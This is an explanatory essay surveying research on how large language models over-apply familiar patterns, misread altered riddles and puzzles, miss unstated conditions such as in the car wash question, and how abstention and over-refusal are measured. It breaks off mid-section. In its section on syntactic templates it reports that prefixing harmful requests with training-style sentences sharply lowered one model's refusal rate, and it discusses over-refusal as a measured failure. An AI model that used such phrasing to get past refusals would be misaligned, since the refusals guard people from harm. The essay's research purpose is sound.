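# Pattern completion, over-generalisation and premature optimisation in large language models, and whether training can counter them

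## What does it mean for a language model to complete a pattern?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building a long answer one token at a time. Developers pretrain the network by feeding it a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the resulting network approximates how language continues in a given context and is not a table of stored replies.

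Pattern completion means continuing a text, or solving a task, in the way that similar material usually goes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a model fresh from pretraining that is asked for the capital of France. It may reply by asking for the capital of Germany, because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text. The model may well have learned that the answer is Paris, but another question is the more likely continuation.

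### From predictor to assistant

Developers turn this predictor into an assistant in several later stages, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate good responses to instructions, which is enough to make it answer a question instead of adding another question. But imitation has limits. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert traces in which a person searched the web, found the results inadequate and searched again before answering. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned the form of a search but not how to judge when to search again.

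Preference tuning comes next in many pipelines. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) states the aim as finding the weights θ that make the model's average reward as high as possible. As a sum over problems and possible responses, that average is:

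$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

Here N is the number of training problems, π(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ answers problem x with response y, and R(y) is the score of 1 or 0 that the program gives that response. If the scheme gives no separate credit for "I don't know", that reply earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess never scores lower than that reply.

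Reinforcement learning of this kind produced today's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the final answer. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes this chain as breaking one difficult prediction into a sequence of steps. For example, producing 408 immediately after "17 × 24 =" is hard, but a model can reach it in three very familiar steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. The paper places pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning at two ends of one spectrum. On this view, a reasoning model still completes patterns, only smaller ones, and if it misreads the question at the start, it can carry that error through a series of otherwise correct steps.

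Even so, "just autocomplete" is not a good description of a language model. Lin accepts it as a description of the mechanism but objects to it as a description of what the finished system can do. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and products then connect the model to tools. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetic databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without tools scored 0.44 at best.

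### Why the habit is useful, and when it becomes an error

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the content words in ordinary passages with nonsense strings and asked models to translate the result back into English. A model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". Word order, word endings and small words such as "the" provided enough information to do this. Translation also worked on a sports report published on the day of the test, which could not have been in the model's training data.

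One of their passages explained that US federal law overrides state law, using a Massachusetts law on hearing aid labels as its example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle almost clause by clause, but it replaced the hearing aids with cigarettes. The model found the meaning wherever the passage's structure determined it, and filled the remaining gaps with something typical. The same process produces both the accurate recovery and the mistaken substitutions, so it is hard to remove the substitutions without affecting the recovery.

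People do something similar. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday puzzles to 142 people and 46 language models. When told that the soup is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove, both groups often answered that the soup gets warmer rather than colder, even though it was not on the stove. Human accuracy averaged 71%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 90%. An error of this kind therefore does not show that a system works differently from human thought, and "pattern matching" by itself explains little. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, nearly everything a model does is pattern matching, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of pattern it learns.

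Completing a pattern becomes an error when a case differs from the usual one in a detail that changes the right response, but the model still gives the usual response. This happens in at least four ways.

A model may report a pattern that is absent. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed image-reading models two lines drawn like a famous optical illusion, except that the lines really did differ in length. The models reported an illusion.

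A language model may follow a familiar template that no longer fits. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Fascendini and colleagues changed the departure to Monday. Three days after Friday is Monday, so there is nothing left to explain, and a model that still answers that Friday is a horse is wrong. This is an example of over-generalisation, which means applying a learned rule, template or behaviour to cases it does not fit.

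A language model may complete a pattern by filling in missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for her dog and asks how much to give. She doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a model that replies with a single dose has made one up.

A model may also commit to an answer too early, when it could have asked for more information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, could request test results one at a time or give its diagnosis. It immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia, without ordering a blood count, and missed the patient's acute leukaemia.

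These categories overlap. The missed leukaemia could also count as completing a familiar template, since pneumonia with shock is one. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Careful reading is enough to solve the cowboy puzzle, which contains all the necessary information, but it cannot supply the dog's weight. The doctor's model only needed to request a test.

### "Premature optimisation"

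People sometimes call this last habit premature optimisation, a programming phrase that Knuth (1974) made famous in *Structured Programming with go to Statements*, where he called it "the root of all evil". (He later credited the phrase to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, but Hoare told Gerwitz (2004), in *Premature optimization is the root of all evil*, that he had no memory of coining it.) Skarupke (2025), in *Revisiting Knuth's "Premature Optimization" Paper*, shows that Knuth was largely defending small improvements in speed, though programmers often quote the line as advice against them. Knuth had just rewritten a search loop to run about 12% faster, and he argued that gains of that size were worthwhile. He objected to programmers tuning code before they have measured which parts of it matter. He thought programmers should ignore small efficiencies about 97% of the time and work carefully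 on the other 3% once they have found where those are.

For a language model, premature optimisation would mean refining a solution before it is clear what the task requires. For example, a user might complain that a report takes too long to appear, and the model might skilfully rewrite the sorting routine when the delay is in the database. (In this field, "optimisation" also has an unrelated technical sense, the adjustment of weights during training.) To show premature optimisation strictly, a researcher would have to show that the model put effort into improving a solution before it had the facts that decide what counts as improvement. That is awkward to measure, and most studies measure something simpler called premature commitment, which means settling on one reading or solution before the information needed to choose it is available.

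Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, call it "premature closure", a medical term for fixing on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Their working definition also covers picking an option in a multiple-choice question from which they had removed the correct one, where waiting would not have helped. Other researchers count answer attempts, meaning replies that commit to an interpretation, and look at whether the model made them too early.

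### Questions with something wrong with them

An underspecified question lacks information needed to determine one right answer or action. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) is an example, because "the championship" could be any of several competitions and "richest" could refer to a club's revenue or its owner's fortune. The paper distinguishes expressions that lack an expected component, expressions that could refer to several things, and expressions whose general meaning is clear but which people can apply from different standpoints. Kirichenko and colleagues also distinguish missing context, such as a word problem with a quantity left out, from unclear user intent.

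Such questions arise in ordinary use. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research assistant. They compared the first and final wordings of each question that a researcher rephrased after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final wording added information. Most often this was the scope of the question, such as a period or a place (45% of the 176), followed by the precise technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). Because the sample includes only rephrased questions, it doesn't show how often people leave such information out.

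A false-premise question contains an untrue assumption. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) include one about leopards with wings. The good reply points out that leopards don't have wings, while the bad one agrees that they are faster than most birds.

In the narrow sense, an "unanswerable" question has no agreed answer and would stay open however much detail the user added. Tests of language models more often use the word in a broad sense, for any question that cannot be given a definite answer as written, including underspecified questions and those with false premises.

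### What a model can do instead of answering

The prednisone question shows the range of responses. The weights and wording here are invented.

| Response | Reply to the owner of the dog |
|---|---|
| Answer | "Give her 100 mg." |
| State an assumption | "Assuming she weighs 20 kg, give her 100 mg." |
| Answer conditionally | "Multiply her weight in kilograms by 5 mg: 50 mg at 10 kg, 100 mg at 20 kg." |
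| Ask | "How much does she weigh?" |
| Abstain | "I can't give a dose, because it depends on her weight." |

The bare answer and the stated assumption contain the same guess, but the owner can notice it only in the second. The conditional answer is arguably the best of the five here, since it is correct for every dog and needs no further exchange. It works because only one number is missing and the formula is short. With six unknowns, the reply would be unreadable and it would be better to ask the owner.

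*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions for asking the user a clarifying question: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user can answer a relevant question, the model could not have got the answer without the user's reply, and the model knows enough to answer once it has that reply. The last condition was often not met in the paper's experiments, and abstaining was then better. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes ambiguity depend on the model. If a question has several plausible readings but the model can reliably supply only one distinct answer among them, it should give that answer. If it can supply none, it should abstain. It should ask for clarification only when different readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give.

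Studies classify these responses differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that gives caveats or answers only part of the question, so several rows of the table could count as abstention. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references, separates hedged replies ("if you meant X…") from requests for clarification. In the narrower and plainer sense, abstention means declining to give a definite answer.

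### Scoring restraint

Suppose someone has trained a model to abstain more. The obvious way to test whether the training worked is to ask the model unanswerable questions. The following table uses made-up numbers to compare two models on 100 such questions and 100 ordinary ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstains | 100 | 70 |
| Unanswerable: gives a definite answer | 0 | 30 |
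| Answerable: correct | 0 | 90 |
| Answerable: wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Answerable: abstains | 100 | 5 |

Model A abstains on every question, so it scores perfectly on the unanswerable ones, where Model B is mediocre. Model A's failure shows only on the 100 answerable questions, where it gets none right. The bottom row counts over-refusal, which means abstaining on questions that the model could and should have answered.

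Averaging the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions is of limited use, because the result depends on the mix of questions. Here Model A responds properly to 100 of the 200 questions and Model B to 160. If 180 of the questions were unanswerable and 20 answerable, and each model behaved as before on each type, Model A would respond properly to 180 and Model B to 144. The two scores therefore need to be reported separately.

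Kirichenko and colleagues use two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were called for. Model A has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, while Model B has 70% and 93%. They found that precision was generally high in the models they tested, so they concentrated on recall. That is reasonable for models that err towards answering, but recall alone would be a poor guide to a model just trained to abstain more, because such training can greatly reduce precision.

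The strictest design is a paired test, which uses two nearly identical versions of each item that differ in one fact, and that fact changes the right response. Researchers can then also measure selectivity, which is how much more often a model acts on a condition when it applies than when it does not.

Handler and colleagues gave five models medical exam questions, half intact and half with the correct option removed, and then added an instruction that encouraged abstention under uncertainty. On the defective questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, the rate at which xAI's Grok 3 still picked an option fell from 75% to 29%, the largest drop and the lowest final rate of the five. Grok 3 would have ranked first on the defective questions alone, but its accuracy on the intact questions also fell, while the other four models lost an average of one percentage point.

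## Do models find patterns that are not there, or follow familiar ones that no longer fit?

Random numbers are a simple test of whether a model will report a pattern that isn't there. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models the first five terms of 724 number series and asked them to explain each series' regularity in one sentence. The title borrows a phrase from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find.

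The series fall into eight categories. Arithmetic series add a fixed number at each step, geometric series multiply by one, and in "difference" series the gaps grow steadily, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22. Three "quasi" categories follow the same rules except that one term is off by 1. The remaining two consist of random numbers, which in one category always increase because each term adds a random amount to the last.

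OpenAI's o3, one of the five models, also judged all the answers. An explanation counted as a success if it fit the five numbers, even if it was not the rule that had generated them. In the five categories without a clean rule, "this series is random" also counted as a success. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prompt that allowed the model to answer "random" if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the average success rate of the five models.

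| Series | Original prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Difference | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Quasi-arithmetic | 41.7% | 53.8% |
| Quasi-geometric | 34.1% | 44.7% |
| Quasi-difference | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Random, increasing | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Random | 26.8% | 78.0% |

The extra sentence raised success on random series from 26.8% to 78.0% without lowering it on ordered ones. Llama 3.3 rose from 0% to 86% on random series and GPT-4.1 from 8% to 83%. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve (31% before, 30% after).

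The gains on the quasi series are less impressive than they look. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 56.8% to 82.7% on quasi-arithmetic series, but it also called 30.9% of them random, up from none before. "Random" is a poor description of a series such as 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, which would be perfectly regular if the second number were 9. The scoring gives credit for that answer, although it is arguably a small case of over-refusal.

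### Some rule always fits

In the original prompt, the user asks what the regularity is, which presupposes that there is one. A model that looks for a rule is therefore doing what the user asked. It can always find one, because infinitely many rules fit any finite list of numbers.

Take 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, one of the random series in the paper. The gaps between neighbours are 31, −24, 16 and 26. The gaps between those gaps are −55, 40 and 10, the next row is 95 and −30, and the last is −125. A quartic, which is a polynomial of degree four, fits all five numbers exactly:

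$$a_n = 2 + 31\binom{n-1}{1} - 55\binom{n-1}{2} + 95\binom{n-1}{3} - 125\binom{n-1}{4}$$

One rule that fits all five numbers gives −68 as the sixth term. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed a different rule, which starts with 2 and 33, then squares the odd numbers 3, 5, 7 and so on, adding 2 at every odd position from the fifth onwards. This rule also fits all five numbers but gives 81 as the sixth term, and the researchers marked it as valid.

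So "there is no pattern here" is not strictly true of any of these series. "Random" describes how the researchers produced the numbers. The better reason to answer "no pattern" is that the available rules explain nothing. The quartic needs five coefficients to reproduce five numbers, so it is no shorter than the list.

But the prompt's pressure to supply a rule does not excuse most of the failures, because the models usually stated rules that did not fit the series. GPT-4.1 explained the same series as alternately adding 31 and subtracting 24. That rule works for 33 and 9 but then gives 40, where the series has 25.

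When o3 judged its own answers on the 100 random series, it rated only 52 as valid. Of those, 28 merely said that the series was random, which leaves 24 rules that fitted and 48 that did not. o3 was a fairly reliable judge, agreeing with the researchers on whether an explanation was acceptable in 20 of 21 trial cases. The result shows that o3 could check a rule but often gave a first answer that failed the check. Ishikawa and colleagues go too far in inferring that o3 asserts patterns it recognises as wrong, because it did the judging in a separate conversation, where the prompt explained how the series had arisen and o3 had only to check a rule that someone else might have written.

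### Connections between ambiguous events

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapts three tasks from psychology and compares nine models with 100 people per task.

In one task, people and language models read two ambiguous scenarios and rated how strongly the events in them were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". One scenario involved a surge of emails and a promotion, and the other involved owners' visits and a rise in prices. People's average rating was 4.34 and the models' was 5.37. The newest model, GPT-5.2, gave 6.24. Its rating rose to 6.98 when direct evidence of a connection was added, and fell to 2.55 when the order of events suggested there was none. The model responded to evidence, but it rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as a connection backed by direct evidence. Asking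 models to reason step by step lowered their average rating, but it was still 11% above the human average.

Another task is harder to interpret. Participants read 26 statements about one animal community, 18 of them favourable, and 13 about another, 9 of them favourable, and then chose a teammate from one of the two. The favourable share is 69% for both, yet the models chose the smaller community only 15% of the time, against 46% for people. Mai and colleagues treat this as an illusory link between being common and being good, but a preference for the larger community is defensible. Someone who initially regards every favourable share as equally likely should estimate each community's share as (favourable + 1)/(total + 2). That gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. The difference is tiny, but it is a reason to pick the larger community when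 the task forces a choice.

A control experiment deals with part of this problem. The researchers reduced the larger community's record to 16 favourable statements out of 24, so that the smaller one was better on either calculation. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time. The margin remains very small, and the researchers discarded replies in which the model declined to choose, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would have declined.

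### Riddles with the trick removed

Models also answer plain questions as if they were trick questions. The riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday comes from an experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, who took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became correct. Another altered riddle is "What do you call a fly with wings?" They gave nine models both versions of every riddle, ten times each, and gave 100 people six riddles each.

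| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People often miss the trick in a riddle, whereas 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was not there. This figure comes from the more lenient of two marking schemes, which accepted an inventive answer to an altered riddle if it made logical sense, so harsh marking does not explain the result.

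The researchers suspected that the models had memorised the original riddles. To check, they gave each model the first 40% of the words of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation of additional recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on the altered version.

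Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same number of riddles, but their scores on the altered versions differ by more than 50 points, so a model that has memorised a famous answer evidently does not always give it.

The experiment has an important limit. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model ran in thinking (reasoning) mode, but they explicitly switched this mode off only for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If any of those defaults included hidden reasoning, the comparison between models is uneven. The prompt also asked for "one definitive answer" with a one-sentence explanation, which left models little room to say that the riddle seemed altered.

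### Is it rational to expect a trick?

Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models do not use the content of a problem to decide whether it needs an inventive answer. They consider the objection that the models are behaving sensibly, because almost every question on the internet that sounds like a riddle is a riddle, and a system that has learned this should look for a trick. They reply that their point holds whether the behaviour is called pattern matching or rational inference from surface features.

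The reply can be put more sharply, because rational inference would have to use the content as well. Bayes' rule says how:

$$\frac{P(\text{trick}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{no trick}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{trick})}{P(\text{no trick})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{trick})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{no trick})}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 99 of every 100 riddle-like questions contain a trick. Before we read the details, the odds of a trick are 99 to 1. We then read that the question describes a three-day stay from Friday to Monday. Someone with a trick in mind would hardly ever write that, so suppose such a text is 1,000 times likelier if there is no trick. The odds of a trick fall to 99 to 1,000, a probability of about 9%. The riddle-like form is therefore a good reason to expect a trick only until we read the dates.

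A better defence of the models is that people misquote riddles. If a user types a famous riddle with one word wrong, they may want the famous answer. That would make the altered text much less surprising, and the factor of 1,000 much too large. In ordinary use, a helpful reply might give the plain answer and mention the original riddle. Still, there seems to be no reason a model can't handle both versions well. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96.0% of the real riddles and 86.0% of the altered ones, so paying attention to the content need not make a model much worse at real riddles.

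### Old solutions to altered puzzles

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same behaviour in logic puzzles. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, changing numbers or conditions so that the answers changed. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

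The models' explanations are more revealing than their scores. In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 equally likely cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants pick the clockwise direction, so the probability is 0. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One of them wrote that it was reading "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", so it had detected the change and reversed it. The variant's wording is clumsy, so treating it as a mistake was not absurd, but the model then solved a different problem from the one it was given.

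In another classic puzzle, a condemned man must choose between three rooms, one of which contains lions that have not eaten for three years. That room is safe because the lions are dead. When the researchers changed three years to three days, the models still chose that room, explaining that after three days without food the lions would be dead or too weak to harm him. The models kept the remembered solution and gave a false reason for it, since lions can go much longer than that without food.

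Some of the answer keys in *PHANTOM RECALL* are debatable. For the lions, the preferred answer is a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", because the fire is in a fireplace. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot day without getting any fur wet, and the accepted answer is that the dog is bald. The exact percentages should therefore be treated with some caution, although the explanations about ants and lions are wrong whichever answer is accepted. Fascendini and colleagues' version of the lion puzzle has a less debatable answer, because one of its three doors leads to an empty room.

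The researchers also tried a prompt that prohibited memorised solutions and unstated assumptions and told the model to check its answer against the question. This raised the scores of five open models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best of them, Qwen, still reached only 56.4%.

### Sentence templates

A model can learn to rely on the grammatical form of a sentence, as well as on whole familiar texts such as riddles and puzzles. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a recurring sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. For example, the template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

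To see whether models tie such templates to subjects, they fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia, using a single template for each type of fact. They then changed the wording in several ways and measured how often the model still produced the linked fact. The figures below give the range across the three models.

| Wording in the test | Still gives the linked fact |
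|---|---|
| As in training | 92–94% |
| Key words replaced by their opposites | 90–93% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13–24% |
| Same meaning, different sentence form | 53–84% |
| Template from another subject | 40–51% |

Replacing words with their opposites hardly changed accuracy, even though it made questions meaningless (e.g. "Where is Paris undefined?"). That result alone could mean that the models had memorised that Paris goes with France. However, accuracy fell by about half when the fact appeared in a sentence whose grammar was typical of another subject (last row). This counts against memorisation, because a memorised pair of names should survive a change of sentence form.

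In the controlled experiment, fluent questions misled the models much more easily than random-word questions, which mostly failed to mislead them. The university's own account, Zewe's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, instead emphasises a random-word example, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model may answer "France".

Sentences typical of particular training data can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on 1,000 harmful requests, of which it normally refused 40%. When they began each request with a sentence typical of a training set that contained no refusals, the refusal rate fell to 2.5%. Sentences typical of mathematics training had mixed effects and sometimes raised the refusal rate.

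It is less certain how far this applies to commercial models. The researchers tested GPT-4o on classifying the sentiment of short texts, using templates they had reworded with synonyms. It was 69% accurate on templates where it had succeeded before the rewording, and 36% accurate on those where it had not. But the researchers do not know whether its training included the original templates, and they call the result speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

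### Newer models with thinking on

Reasoning models can have this problem too. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reported that leading models often lost more than 60% of their accuracy when one condition in a simple school problem was changed, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 was among those that failed. Later tests report smaller losses, but they use different problems, so the figures do not show a trend. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off is more informative.

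In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight model families, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on famous probability paradoxes and on the same problems retold as different stories. The models were almost perfect on most of the famous versions. On the retold versions, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and the configurations without thinking did worst. Some of that loss may come from the stories being harder to follow. But stronger models sometimes recognised the original problem, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

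One of their problems changes the Monty Hall problem so that the contestant should keep her first door instead of switching. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal, and the contestant does better to switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which only she can recognise. The host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both of the other doors do, and reveals the sheep she doesn't want.

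If she first picked the valuable sheep, which has probability 1/3, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If she picked the ordinary sheep, he could not have shown it. If she picked the car, also with probability 1/3, he had an even chance of showing it. The probability that she already has the sheep she wants is therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and she should stay. Several models told her to switch.

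The average score across all configurations was 59% on the study's 20 counterintuitive problems and 96% on ordinary textbook exercises. GPT-5.4 with thinking on did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%. Turning thinking on clearly helped most models on these problems, though not Mistral Large 3.

The benefit was smaller on *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 commonsense questions like the one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. With thinking, Claude's score rose 20 points on questions that invite a stereotyped assumption and fell 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word. But each category has only five questions, so 20 points is equivalent to one question.

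A change of model generation made a much larger difference on the same questions. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, 31 points below GPT-5.4 without thinking. But greater capability does not help on every task. *MedEinst* (2026) used pairs of medical cases in which a detail rules out the familiar diagnosis, and found no meaningful relation between a model's size and its resistance to the trap. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than weaker models on the ordinary cases, but its trap rate of 60.9% was higher than that of some weaker models. In the experiment by Mai and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rated the connection between ambiguous events as stronger than GPT-4o did, at 6.24 against 5.89. Newer models seem to have become better at spotting an altered puzzle, but their caution about weak evidence does not seem to have improved as much.

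## Do models miss unstated conditions, or apply them everywhere?

The altered riddles contain every fact needed to solve them, but in everyday requests people leave out facts they take for granted, and a model has to supply these. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four leading models, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

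The question spread widely, and Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put it to each model as a forced choice between "walk" and "drive", with a field for the reasoning. On a single run, 42 models wrongly chose walking. Over ten more runs, only five models were right every time, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same forced choice, 71.5% chose driving, so the question is not trivial for people either.

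A model can choose "drive" without taking the car into account. Perplexity's Sonar chose it on the single run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but chose walking each time. The viral question also can't distinguish understanding from a habit of picking the safer-looking option, which would lead a model to answer "drive" even to someone who doesn't need a car.

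In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether models miss unstated conditions or apply them everywhere. They published a first version in March 2026 and have since revised several of its conclusions.

### Distance still sways the answer

The researchers first examined seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. They did not let the models write a reply. Instead, they measured how probable each model made the words "walk" and "drive" as its immediate final answer, and computed a score:

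$$s = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. At 2.2, for example, "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in two tasks, washing a car and buying a coffee. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far, so the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, distance should not matter, so a model that understood this would produce a flat curve below zero.

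None of the seven did. In each model the car wash curve fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee curve (the correlations were 0.80 to 0.97), only lower:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - c$$

Here d is the distance and c is the average gap between the curves, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. The models therefore treated the need to bring the car as a reason to drive, to be weighed against the short distance, when it should have ruled out walking. The table shows four of the models.

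| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average gap c | Shortest tested distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B is the only one of the seven models that gets the car wash question right. The table shows that its gap is almost the same as that of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, but its initial preference for walking is slight, so a small shift is enough to change its answer. Qwen3-4B responds far more strongly to the car wash and still gets the question wrong, because its initial preference for walking is very large.

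So a model can reach the right answer without treating the condition as decisive. This happened more often when the researchers varied how far someone had to carry a large purchase home. Four of six models chose the workable option at every distance, but their curves still resembled those for a task without the obstacle.

The gap is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. The scores also reflect immediate answers, without written reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six phrasings of the car wash question here, but was right in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, where it wrote out its reasoning. The wording and settings also differed, so the reasoning may not explain the different results, but the curves are not a reliable guide to what a model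 will tell a user.

The March version claimed that the distance influenced models 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal. The researchers got this range by replacing each phrase with one of opposite meaning, such as "100km away" for the distance and "buy a coffee" for the goal. With vaguer replacements, the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 18.7, and the researchers now treat it only as a rough ranking.

We can't tell from a curve of this kind whether a model never worked out that the car was needed, or worked it out and gave it too little weight. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found some evidence for the second possibility in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They could tell from the internal activity of two open-weight models whether such a condition applied, with 94.5% and 88.0% accuracy, but that signal was only weakly related to the models' answers.

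### Other cues and conditions

To find out whether the problem extends beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Each of its main scenarios combines a tempting cue with an unstated condition. The cue may be that an option is near, fast or cheap, or has a name that sounds right. The conditions are of five kinds:

| Condition | Example | Average accuracy of 14 models |
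|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% |

So the car wash question is an example of the hardest kind. Stronger cues also lowered accuracy. The researchers wrote 19 scenarios with a strong, a medium and a weak cue each, and average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue. The March version had reported no consistent effect, but it had not matched the scenarios in this way.

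HOB also includes 141 rewrites in which the condition no longer applies, and average accuracy on these was 73.9%, against 84.2% on the originals. This suggests that models often act on conditions that are absent, but the rewrites differ too much from the originals to prove it. For example, one original is about washing a car before a road trip, and its rewrite is about collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. When the researchers audited 100 pairs, the versions differed in length by an average of 10 words, and only 4% of the pairs met the standard they later set for a close match.

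### Measuring selectivity

That standard is the basis of CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which one small edit removes the condition and leaves the goal and the two options untouched. The versions never differ in length by more than two words. An invented pair in the same style would be:

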